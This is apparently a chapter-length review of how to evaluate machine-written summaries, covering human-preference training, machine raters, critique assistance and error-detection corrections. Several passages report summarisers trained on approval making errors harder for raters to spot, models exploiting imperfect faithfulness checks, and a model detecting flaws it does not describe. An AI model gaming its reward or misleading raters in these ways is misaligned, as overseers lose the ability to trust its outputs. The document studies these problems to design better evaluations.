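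The reply is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but a less reasonable defence of the claim that Wen and colleagues used a "standard RLHF pipeline". OpenAI's reward model in 2020 received the post along with the summary. A developer who wanted accurate answers would also normally let the model read the text it was answering questions about. The experiment is better evidence about training on approval when neither the model nor the reward has adequate access to the source. The later rounds of OpenAI's book summaries are a milder case, because raters could check those summaries against earlier ones but not against the book.

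To test the effect of better access to the source text, Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, which required a newer Llama model that could process longer texts. They also had the model in training reason before answering, and they changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

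The researchers then went back to using missing and shortened passages but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that access to the passage accounts for most of the gain. However, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they repeated the original training. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have made that difference, and they didn't have the computing time to find out which.

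The rerun left out the human raters. The new model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those answers. The rerun shows that access to the source made this model more accurate, but a more accurate model could still make errors that are harder to notice. Testing that would require giving raters the wrong answers from before and after the corrected training.

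One result in the original paper suggests that a better reward would help with this too. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on correctness, and tested them with human raters on 160 of the questions and programs. Correctness increased, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the other rewards. On the text questions, raters often said they were unsure, because training had improved the model's choice of answer but not its explanations.

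### Rewards that check the source

Such a reward needs an answer key, which summaries don't have. The closest substitute is an automatic score that compares a summary with its source. Two recent papers compare summarisers trained on human preferences with ones trained to be more faithful.

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, rely on models' tendency to be more faithful when they choose likely words. For each source text, the model writes one summary by searching for a highly probable sequence of words and another by picking words more randomly. Training treats the first as better without checking either summary.

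In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) generate pairs of similar summaries and score each summary with two automatic measures of how well the source supports it. They keep a pair only if both measures favour the same summary, which excludes about 27% to 37% of pairs.

Pairs of similar summaries are useful because the model has little to learn from except the differences between them. If two Harwick summaries are identical except that one mentions a free bus to Denby and the other a new pool there, the model can't learn to prefer the first for its style or length. But the labels then have to be accurate about which summary is better. When Choi and colleagues used two similar summaries and assumed that the more probable one was better, the model almost stopped producing usable summaries.

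Both papers use direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It uses the same loss as OpenAI's 2020 reward model but replaces the reward r(x, y) with

β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. This is the quantity that OpenAI used as a penalty for drifting. Training makes the preferred summary more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start.

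The table shows results for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Reddit posts. AlignScore and FactCC automatically measure whether a source supports a summary, and neither paper used them for training.

| Training | AlignScore: Choi | AlignScore: Ye | FactCC: Choi | FactCC: Ye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of references | 89.2 | 89.6 | 64.2 | 30.9 |
| Human preferences, reinforcement learning | 83.1 | 81.5 | 54.4 | 34.1 |
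| Human preferences, direct optimisation | 88.1 | | 61.7 | |
| More probable summary preferred | 91.6 | 92.3 | 72.1 | 37.5 |
| Source checks that agree | | 93.8 | | 46.0 |

In every comparison in the table, AlignScore was lower after training on human preferences. Ye and colleagues found the same for two other models, though one model's score fell by only 1.2 points. Choi and colleagues used preferences from OpenAI's 2020 experiment, whose raters were well trained and had read the posts. So giving raters the source doesn't guarantee that training on their choices improves faithfulness, at least by these measures.

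The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The second row covers a single publicly released model, which both papers scored. Its FactCC score was 54.4 in one paper and 34.1 in the other, and it was below the score for imitation only in the first. Longer summaries also contain more claims that can fail a check, so some of the drop may come from raters' preference for length. None of these scores measures how noticeable the errors were, and a model can become less faithful in ways that any careful reader would spot.

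Source checks also miss some errors, and a model can learn to exploit this. Ye and colleagues sometimes made summaries less faithful when they used only one of their two measures as the guide. For example, a DeepSeek model's AlignScore on Reddit posts fell from 89.1 to 85.6 with one measure but rose to 90.9 when both had to agree. Requiring agreement removes errors that only one measure makes, but not those that both make. The final evaluation also used automatic measures, so human checks of the summaries would make the gains more convincing.

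A model can also satisfy a source check by writing less. Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the overall quality of summaries of 500 sources from each dataset. It preferred summaries from models trained on source checks to those from models trained on human preferences only 39% to 43% of the time. Its explanations said that the preferred summaries contained more detail. The researchers considered some of that detail unnecessary and say that their models left it out to reduce the risk of errors. But some readers may need the omitted detail. A summary that says only that the Harwick pool will close would pass any check of faithfulness, even if the reader needs to know about the bus to Denby.

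Copying is another safe strategy, as OpenAI's 2019 model showed. When Choi and colleagues repeated their training for several rounds, the summaries became more faithful but copied more of their wording from the posts.

Choi and colleagues also ran a small test of whether people prefer the summaries that AlignScore rates as more faithful. They selected 100 pairs, each with one summary from their own model and one from a model trained directly on human preferences. In half the pairs, AlignScore gave their model's summary a score above 0.5 and the other a score of 0.5 or less. In the other half, the scores were the other way round. People chose the higher-scoring summary in 69 of the 100 pairs. The paper also reports that its model won 51% of the comparisons, but this is weak evidence of which model is better, because the researchers selected the pairs so that AlignScore favoured each model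 equally often.

In the other 31 pairs, people may have missed an error, noticed it but liked the summary better anyway, or been right where AlignScore was wrong. The reported results give only one choice per pair, so they can't separate these explanations. Also asking the same people which summary the post supports better would help distinguish errors they missed from errors they accepted.

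## Machine-written critiques and machine raters

When raters can't check everything, a language model can help them or take their place. Its help can lead raters to find about 50% more flaws or to accept more than twice as many false answers, depending on what the model shows them. Replacing raters is cheaper, but a machine rater can also score summaries without relying much on the source.

### Eight suggested flaws

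Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested machine-written critiques as an aid to people judging topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and its last words identify him as "Minecraft Steve". A summary of the setting called it a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned a video game.

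Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to imitate human-written summaries and critiques. They asked raters to list every flaw they could find in summaries of passages roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest. Each human writer produced an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one, with a severe flaw that was hard to spot. The writer also recorded the flaw, so the researchers could count how often raters found it.

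With help, raters found about 50% more flaws overall. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The table shows how their critiques compared with the planted flaws.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
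| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid critiques per summary that raised something new | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The first row is the best evidence that the critiques helped, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the summary. The 18-point gain has a margin of error of about 14 points, and raters still missed more than half the planted flaws. The increase in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance.

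The second row shows a similar share of invalid critiques with and without help, but raters wrote more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. This is a minor drawback if someone will check each critique. If every critique lowers a summary's score, however, more summaries will lose marks for faults they don't have.

The suggestions may also have drawn attention away from other errors. Assisted raters adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unassisted raters found in total. Since the total rose by about half, assisted raters must have written about half as many critiques of their own as unassisted raters did. But some probably clicked on a suggested flaw they would have found anyway. A better test would be whether assisted raters were less likely than unassisted raters to catch planted flaws that none of the suggestions mentioned.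 The researchers released the suggestions and the planted flaws, so others could check this.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried to help raters choose between two summaries, the judgement that preference training uses. They treated the combined view of five unassisted raters as the right answer. Human-written critiques made a single rater more accurate by this standard, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small and within the noise. An assisted rater got no credit for catching an error that all five had missed, so the results may have understated the benefit of critiques.

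### Flaws a model can detect but not describe

The same model also learned to predict whether a summary had any flaws, without naming them. To compare these predictions with the model's critiques, the researchers had it write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, a person judged how valid and serious each critique was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious critique.

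The first method chose better summaries, so the model's predictions contained information about quality that its critiques did not convey. The gap was about the same for larger models. This gap limits how much critiques can help, because a rater can't act on a flaw that the model detects but doesn't describe.

Saunders and colleagues suggest a less worrying explanation, that the model may have recognised the style of writers whose summaries often had flaws, without detecting any particular flaw. But that doesn't easily explain another of their tests, in which the model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. The same person wrote both summaries in each pair, and the model's direct prediction still did better than a score based on its best critique. Misleading summaries may have a style of their own, though. The gap also depends on the task, and the critiques did better in tests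 of addition and reading comprehension.

### When the help is wrong

A mistaken critique of a summary tends to cause a false alarm, while an explanation of why a summary is correct can lead a rater to accept an error. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers about three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were false. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had only a language model's explanation.

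| Help | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column gives an estimate of the share of false answers that people accepted. If 30% of answers are false, this share is 0.5 + (A − C)/0.6, where A is the share of all answers accepted and C is the share of judgements that were correct. People with the explanation accepted more than twice as many false answers as people with the article, but they also accepted about 98% of the true answers, so the three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

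The explanations were a particularly bad kind of help because the prompt told the model to justify the answer, while participants heard that a different AI would check whether it was correct. Some explanations still included objections to false answers. A more neutral prompt would probably have misled fewer people. The effect was stronger for lists and short summaries than for simple facts, so it could be stronger still for full summaries.

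Other experiments have found the same tendency outside summarisation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared ten kinds of help for people checking single sentences from a chatbot against evidence from the web. People relied too much on the model when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better on sentences where the model was right, and no worse where it was wrong. This benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and the more directive kinds of help began to make them less accurate.

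Critiques that point to a specific error are easier to check than general judgments. A rater can check "The article promises a bus to Denby, not a new pool" in seconds by finding one sentence. Given "The summary leaves out the main point", the rater has to read the whole article or trust the model. Most of the extra critiques in the OpenAI experiment concerned omissions, so many were probably of this second kind.

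Jain and colleagues also divided the work between people and the model. They ran the model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used its majority verdict when enough of the runs agreed. People judged the other 280 sentences and were right on 71.3% of them, while the model was right on 60.5%. Across all the sentences, the combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. Its accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also had the evidence.

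These figures imply that the model was wrong about nearly 8% of the sentences it judged alone. No person reviewed those sentences, so the arrangement depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong.

### A machine rater without the article

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, tested how much a machine rater uses the source by having GPT-3.5 Turbo score the *SummEval* news summaries with and without the article. The table shows how closely its scores matched the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau.

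| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the article | 0.346 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.330 | 0.291 |
| Without the article | 0.291 | 0.167 | 0.212 | 0.183 | 0.213 |

Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, GPT-3.5 and the experts ordered about 67% of pairs the same way on relevance when the model had the article, and 59% when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%, so the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing without the article, even though nobody can properly judge relevance from the summary alone.

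Liu, Fabbri and colleagues collected human ratings with and without the article, and the two sets were also closely correlated. However, that test compared averages for whole systems, while this one compares a model's scores with experts' scores.

GPT-3.5 may have inferred relevance from the quality of the writing, since systems that write badly may also choose facts badly. It may also have seen the articles in training, a possibility that Stureborg and colleagues raise for well-known datasets like this one. Newer models may make more use of the article, but a higher correlation with expert ratings would not by itself show this. Repeating the test on any model only requires another set of ratings with the source removed.

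GPT-4 also favoured predictable wording, which had little to do with the source. The researchers measured predictability by perplexity, or how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Summaries that GPT-4 scored 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 8.15 for those it scored 2. For summaries the experts gave those same scores, the averages were 6.36 and 6.80. GPT-4 even tended to score summaries higher when the article itself was more predictable, which the experts did not do.

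The problem was worse when GPT-4 gave all four scores in one response. Its scores for coherence and consistency then had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for people's scores. The crowd workers in *SummEval* had also tended to give a summary similar scores on every criterion. The researchers recommend asking a model for each score in a separate prompt.

### Asking the same question three times

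Machine raters can also give different answers to the same question, because they choose their words partly at random. Haldar and Hockenmaier asked three models whether summaries were consistent with their sources, and repeated each question three times in the same words. Accuracy in the table is the average of a model's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would give 50%.

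| Model | Alpha across runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off randomness hurts accuracy, but the drop from an ordinary single run is at most 0.7 points and does not exceed the standard deviation between runs for any model. The more serious problem is that a model without randomness gives the same answer every time, which hides how easily the answer could have been different.

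Taking a majority vote helped, but less than it would have if the errors were independent. With independent errors, three runs of Qwen 3 would give the right majority answer about 89% of the time, but the actual figure was 80.6%. Most of its errors must therefore recur from run to run, and more runs would not remove them.

Machine raters can still agree with experts more closely than crowd workers do. On the *SummEval* summaries, the highest agreement between a model and the experts was 0.726, for consistency. Crowd workers' agreement with the experts did not exceed 0.247 on any quality.

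### Coarse and fine-grained feedback

How researchers ask for a judgement also affects which summaries a machine rater prefers. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) used ten large language models and three older, smaller summarisers, such as BART, to summarise 14,000 texts. Another language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, then rated the summaries in two ways.

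For coarse feedback, it scored each summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. For fine-grained feedback, it judged smaller units, and the scores were percentages:

- faithfulness = faithful sentences / all sentences
- completeness = key facts included / all key facts
- conciseness = sentences containing a key fact / all sentences

The researchers used the average scores to build training pairs of summaries. The chosen summary in a pair had to score at least 4 out of 5, or 80%, and the rejected one had to score at least 1 point, or 20 percentage points, lower.

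| Feedback | Large models' share of chosen summaries | Large models' share of rejected summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 94.9% | 18.8% |
| Fine-grained | 80.7% | 69.1% |

When the feedback was fine-grained, most of the rejected summaries came from large models, as Song and colleagues emphasise, but so did most of the chosen ones. Large models had written about 77% of all the summaries, so fine-grained feedback favoured them only slightly, while coarse feedback favoured them heavily.

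The coarse feedback could still be right, since the large models' summaries may have been much better. Its correlation with human scores was 0.589, compared with 0.649 for fine-grained feedback. The difference is modest, and the fine-grained version had an advantage because the human scores also came from judging sentences and key facts.

The researchers then trained a smaller version of Llama 3 on each set of pairs. They also tried feedback from a judge that was the same size as the model being trained and gave each summary only one overall score. Crowd workers checked 70 summaries from each resulting model.

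| Training feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| Small judge, one score | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| Large judge, three coarse scores | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Large judge, fine-grained scores | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |

Fine-grained feedback gave the best results on all three measures, while training on the small judge's scores lowered faithfulness. The 98.0% figure is probably too high, because the checkers came from Mechanical Turk, where workers had accepted nearly all of the Reddit story summaries, including many with errors. Raters who miss errors could still rank the models correctly, but only if they miss a similar share of each model's errors.

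### Agreement through shared errors

Researchers often justify a machine rater by showing that it agrees with people, but that agreement is weak evidence if both reward the same surface features. Human raters in several experiments preferred longer summaries, and Stureborg and colleagues cite earlier findings that machine raters also favor longer texts. A machine rater could therefore match human preferences quite well just by favoring longer summaries.

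A better machine rater may even agree with people less. Suppose that in one pair out of five, the worse summary is smoother, like Summary A in the Harwick example, and both people and the machine choose it. On the other pairs, people and the machine are each right 90% of the time, independently. They will agree on about 86% of all pairs, but each will be right on only 72%.

If a new version of the machine checks the article more carefully and gets half of the misleading pairs right, its accuracy rises to 82%, but its agreement with people falls to about 76%. A developer who used human agreement as the test would keep the old version. Correcting for chance would not help, because the old version's extra agreement comes from a bias it shares with people.

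The same problem affects any finding based only on machine scores, such as the 2026 result that human-written summaries had a larger lead on longer research papers. Testing a machine rater on planted flaws like those in the OpenAI experiment would credit it for catching errors that people miss.

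## Designing an evaluation that separates appeal from accuracy

An evaluation can separate a summary's appeal from its accuracy by having raters judge the writing before they see the source and check the facts afterwards. It also has to measure how many errors the raters miss, because otherwise a system whose errors are harder to spot will look more accurate than it is. A protocol that does all this has eight steps. Each step takes time or money, and a team choosing between two headline writers could reasonably skip some that a hospital would need.

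### Say who the summary is for

The researchers start by writing down the quality they want to measure and what the reader will use the summary for. Otherwise, each rater imagines a different reader, and the scores mix several standards.

Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary of a Reddit post by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. When they moved to news articles, they told raters to care less about flowing sentences, because the published highlights were bullet points, and less about matching the writer's intent, which had mattered for posts that asked for advice.

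For the Harwick story, the purpose might be to tell people who swim at Mill Street, in 30 words, what they need to know. Before seeing any summary, someone lists the important points: the pool is closing, it shuts on 30 June, and a free bus will run to the pool in Denby. Summary B has all three, while Summary A gets the last one wrong. If the summary were for people who follow the council, the list might be the vote count, the repair cost and the petition, and B would have one of the three and A none.

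Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of "targeted evaluation", partly to keep raters' general tastes out of the scores. The researchers should also decide at this point whether a summary may include true information from outside the source. This takes an hour or two of discussion, but the result applies only to the reader they had in mind.

### Rate the writing before the source appears

Raters who have the source article may still report their first impression of the prose. To find out whether they do, the second step is to collect ratings with and without the source. These can come from two separate groups, or from the same raters scoring each summary before and after they see the source. The question should be worded the same in both conditions, which it was not in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

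Having the same raters give both scores requires fewer ratings than using separate raters, because a rater's generosity raises both scores and cancels out of the difference between them. If a rater's two scores have a correlation of r, the variance of that difference is 1 − r times what it would be with separate raters. For the four raters whose own scores Liu and colleagues compared, r was about 0.4, so a similar study would need roughly 60% as many ratings as one with separate raters.

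But some of that correlation may be carry-over. A rater who has just given Summary A 6 out of 7 may be reluctant to drop to 2 after learning from the article that there is no new pool. Experimenters often handle carry-over by reversing the order for half the participants, but that can't work here because raters who have read the article can't then score the summaries as if they hadn't. Experimenters can instead measure carry-over by having a small extra group score the summaries with the source from the start. If the returning raters give A an average of 5 and the new group gives it 3, carry-over raised the returning raters' average by about two points.

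Having separate groups rate appeal and accuracy is safer when raters are easy to hire. When only a few people are qualified, such as physicians, the same raters can rate both, with a few new raters as a check.

The third step is to have raters score coherence before they see the source, and faithfulness and coverage afterward. The software locks the coherence score before showing the source. At this first stage, raters can also write down what they think the summary means, as OpenAI's raters did in 2020. Scoring coherence first prevents raters from using their knowledge of the story to fill gaps in a confusing summary. A good first impression can still raise the faithfulness score, so a careful team would assign coherence and faithfulness to different people and pay for the extra reading.

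Researchers should ask for an overall preference last, if at all, because it can hide a trade-off like the one between informativeness and coherence in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*.

### Check the claims one at a time

In the fourth step, raters check each claim in the summary separately and mark the source passage that supports or contradicts it. This makes them less likely to accept a false claim just because the rest of the summary is good.

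The evidence for having someone else mark the passages first is poor, although it would be quicker. Krishna and colleagues changed 50 claims in human-written story summaries by swapping names or adding negations, and left another 50 unchanged. Raters then judged claims with no passages marked, with passages marked by a program, or with passages marked by the researchers.

| Passages marked by | Correct judgements | Agreement (kappa) | Seconds per claim | Seconds per claim, first five |
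|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| A program | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| The researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Even the hand-marked passages did not make raters more accurate. They saved time on the first few claims, but raters soon knew the story well enough not to need them. Nearly all of the five raters who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole source anyway.

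It therefore makes more sense for raters to read the source and mark the relevant passages themselves. This may not make them more accurate either, but it leaves a record that a second person can check quickly. "Contradicted" and "no support found" should be separate answers, because the second may only mean that the rater didn't look hard enough. At 41 seconds per claim, a summary with 20 claims takes about 14 minutes.

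To measure coverage, raters mark which of the important points listed in the first step appear in the summary, much as they would with ACUs.

### Keep length out of the comparison

Raters often prefer longer summaries, so the fifth step is to keep length constant or adjust for it. The simplest method is to enforce a word limit, though this may penalise a system that would have used a few more words well.

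A regression like the one Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used in 2020 can also adjust for length, but only if the systems' summaries overlap in length. When they tried their Reddit-trained models on news articles, the summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on the published highlights, and too few were of similar length to compare directly.

Another of their tests gives an idea of how much length matters. They had people make small edits to improve summaries, then asked others to choose between the original and edited versions. People preferred the edited version 84% of the time overall, but only 76% of the time when the edit had made the summary shorter. The larger reward model preferred it 83% of the time overall and 63% when it was shorter. Some of the shorter versions may have lost something useful, so bias doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop. But the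 reward model's drop was more than twice as large as people's, so training a summariser on its scores rewards length more than the raters' own preferences would.

### Measure how many errors the raters miss

Suppose that 30 of every 100 claims in a system's summaries are false. Raters mark 18 of the 30 false claims as errors (a detection rate of 60%) and wrongly mark 7 of the 70 true claims (a false-alarm rate of 10%). They mark 25 claims in total, so the observed error rate is 25%.

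Suppose training on human approval makes the errors subtler, so that raters detect only 30% of them. There are still 30 false claims, but raters mark only 9 + 7 = 16 claims as false. The observed error rate has fallen by more than a third, even though the summaries are no more accurate.

The sixth step guards against this by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many the raters find. Let t be the true error rate, o the observed rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Raters mark a share d of the false claims and a share f of the true ones, so

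o = d × t + f × (1 − t) = f + t × (d − f)

Solving for t gives

t = (o − f) / (d − f)

After training, the estimated error rate is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10), or 30%, which is correct. But a researcher who measured detection only once, before training, would calculate (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 12%. The error rate would appear to have fallen from 30% to 12%, a larger false improvement than in the uncorrected figures. Researchers therefore have to measure detection separately for each system.

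*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Most recent work applies it to machine raters, but the arithmetic is the same for people. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a real case in which sharing a detection rate went wrong. Machine judges marked two models' answers to biology questions, and for one judge, d − f was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with rates measured on only one of them, a comparison favoured the worse model with high confidence. In simulations, a shared correction could also be less accurate than no correction.

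The correction is also imprecise when raters detect few errors, because it divides by a small number. If the researchers have 1,000 ordinary claims, 200 planted errors and 200 claims they know to be true, all independent, the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points before training and 21 after it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false-alarm rate for one set of films was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

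In the extreme case, raters report no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a zero from a weak checker can't be used to estimate the true error rate unless someone has independently measured what the checker misses.

Even a good checker's results can need correcting when what it looks for is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a machine judge to find pairs of peer-review comments that made the same criticism. The judge detected 87.1% of such pairs and wrongly flagged 3.2% of other pairs. Correcting for these errors barely changes an observed rate of 20%, but it lowers an observed rate of 5% to about 2%, because most of the pairs flagged in that case are false alarms. The paper reports the raw and corrected rates side by side so that readers can see the effect of the correction.

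### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Krishna and colleagues' raters judged 93% of claims correctly when half contained a planted error, so they detected at least 86% of the errors. They checked one claim at a time, and a swapped name can be easy to spot. Unassisted raters in OpenAI's critique experiment found only 27% of the flaws that writers had tried to hide. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on who plants the errors and how raters look for them.

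The corrected error rate depends heavily on whether planted errors are as hard to detect as natural ones. Suppose raters detect 30% of natural errors after training, as before, but 45% of planted ones. The formula then gives an error rate of 17% instead of 30%. If the planted errors are too hard and raters detect only 20% of them, it gives 60%.

One solution is to use errors the systems actually made, which look natural. Careful checkers find errors in each system's summaries, correct some of them, and give other raters a mixture of originals and corrected versions. But the checkers can only use errors they have found, which are probably easier to find than the rest, so the detection rate will still tend to be too high.

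Another solution is to do without a detection rate. Fiedler also tests a method that starts from a careful audit of a random sample and uses the ordinary ratings only to adjust it:

t = audit rate + λ × (raters' rate on the other claims − raters' rate on the audited claims)

Suppose an audit of 200 claims finds that 30% are false. Ordinary raters marked 14% of those claims as false and 16% of 1,000 others, which suggests that the audited sample had slightly fewer errors than usual. Setting λ = 1 adds the full two-point difference to the audit result, giving an estimate of 32%. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ shrinks towards zero if the ordinary ratings carry little information. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed better with weak judges than the detection-rate formula.

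An audit avoids the question of whether planted errors resemble natural ones, but each system needs a separate audit. Auditors also miss errors, and *STORYSUMM* reports that its own researchers did so even with short stories. A team with the resources could also plant errors in the audited summaries to see how many the auditors miss.

Planted errors also add to the workload and can change raters' behaviour. If raters see a glaring error in every other summary, they will probably check more carefully than usual. It is better to plant errors sparingly and leave the altered summaries out of the system's ordinary scores.

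### Settle what the source can settle

The seventh step is to resolve disagreements. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long machine-written text. About 30% described how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote.

A majority vote is a bad way to count errors that are hard to detect. If each of three raters independently detects 60% of false claims, a majority detects 65%. If each detects 30%, a majority detects only 22%. Voting also removes most false alarms. In the example above, the observed error rate would fall from 21% before training to 8% after it, even though the true rate is 30% both times. This false improvement is larger than with a single rater.

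It is better to send every claim that any rater marks to an adjudicator, who reads the relevant passage and decides. At least one of the three raters would mark 94% of the false claims before training and 66% after it, so a perfect adjudicator would confirm 28 of the 30 false claims before training and 20 after it. This is still a false improvement, though a smaller one, so researchers need to measure the detection rate of the whole procedure, including the adjudicator. The adjudicator would also have to check 39 to 47 of every 100 claims, which is expensive.

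The adjudicator should not know which system wrote a claim or what the raters decided. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form for human labelers also showed the machine judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases labels towards that verdict. Including some claims that no rater marked would keep the adjudicator from assuming that every claim is suspect, and would catch a few errors the raters missed.

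Preferences need no adjudicator, and the researchers can simply report the split.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the researchers also ask raters to choose between two systems' summaries. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real preference for one system, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the true preference is p, the number of comparisons they need is about

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

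The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real preference. For a preference of 60%, n is 194. For 55%, it is about 780, because halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

None of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed used a calculation like this to choose a sample size. Among those that reported their sample size, the median was 170 items. With 170 independent comparisons, researchers have about a 75% chance of detecting a 60% preference and a 25% chance of detecting a 55% preference.

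The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Three raters who judge the same pair will tend to agree, so their votes provide less information than three votes on different pairs. If the correlation between their votes is 0.3, the researchers need 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as many votes, or about 310 votes on 104 sources instead of 194 votes on 194 sources. One vote per source therefore takes less rater time overall if raters spend most of their time reading.

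With only one vote per source, though, researchers can't measure agreement between raters. Stiennon and colleagues compromised by giving most comparisons to a single rater and drawing 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. The votes should also come from many people, because 194 votes from two raters mostly reflect their tastes.

### Source access and strength of optimisation

These steps can measure how well a finished system performs. To find out whether training on human approval misleads raters, researchers would have to vary both the strength of that training and the raters' access to the source in one experiment. They could train one model to several strengths, as Stiennon and colleagues did by weakening the KL penalty, and have raters judge every version under each kind of access.

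The table continues the earlier example with invented figures. It shows the share of claims that raters accept as true.

| What raters have | Light optimisation | Heavy optimisation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| Source, limited time | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Source, full audit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The interaction is the difference between the two rows' changes in acceptance. If training had improved only the appeal of the summaries and raters used the source well, acceptance would rise in the first row but not in the second, and the interaction would be about 10 points. Here it is only 1 point, which looks reassuring because raters with the source seem to confirm that the summaries are more accurate.

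The audit shows that they aren't. Training misled raters who had the source by 9 points, which is the interaction between the second and third rows. An experiment with only the first two rows couldn't distinguish a model that had improved from one that had misled both groups of raters.

The audit makes this experiment expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point interaction, researchers would need about 720 independent judgements in each of the four cells involved, or fewer if the same claims appear in both rows.

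No published study appears to have run the whole design. Liu and colleagues compared ratings with and without the source but did not vary the training. Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of optimisation but gave all their raters the post. Wen and colleagues come closest to the lower two rows, though they used questions about long passages instead of summaries. Their figures for accepted wrong answers imply that detection fell from 59% to 35% with one reward and from 53% to 30% with the other, so the invented fall from 60% to 30% is plausible, although the objections to their training set-up still apply.

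Researchers could collect part of the missing data without training a new model. The comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released include summaries from three versions of one summariser, at KL distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 from the starting model. Raters who could read the post compared these with the reference summaries 981, 215 and 208 times, respectively. New raters could judge the same pairs without the post. This would be an easy first check, but the samples at 9.4 and 19 are too small to detect a modest interaction, and a KL distance of 19 is far below the 250 at which the summaries had become absurd.

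### Give readers something to do with the summary

Readers usually want a summary so they can act or answer a question without reading the source. Researchers can test directly whether a summary allows this, but they seldom do. Krishna and colleagues found only one such test among the 162 papers they surveyed.

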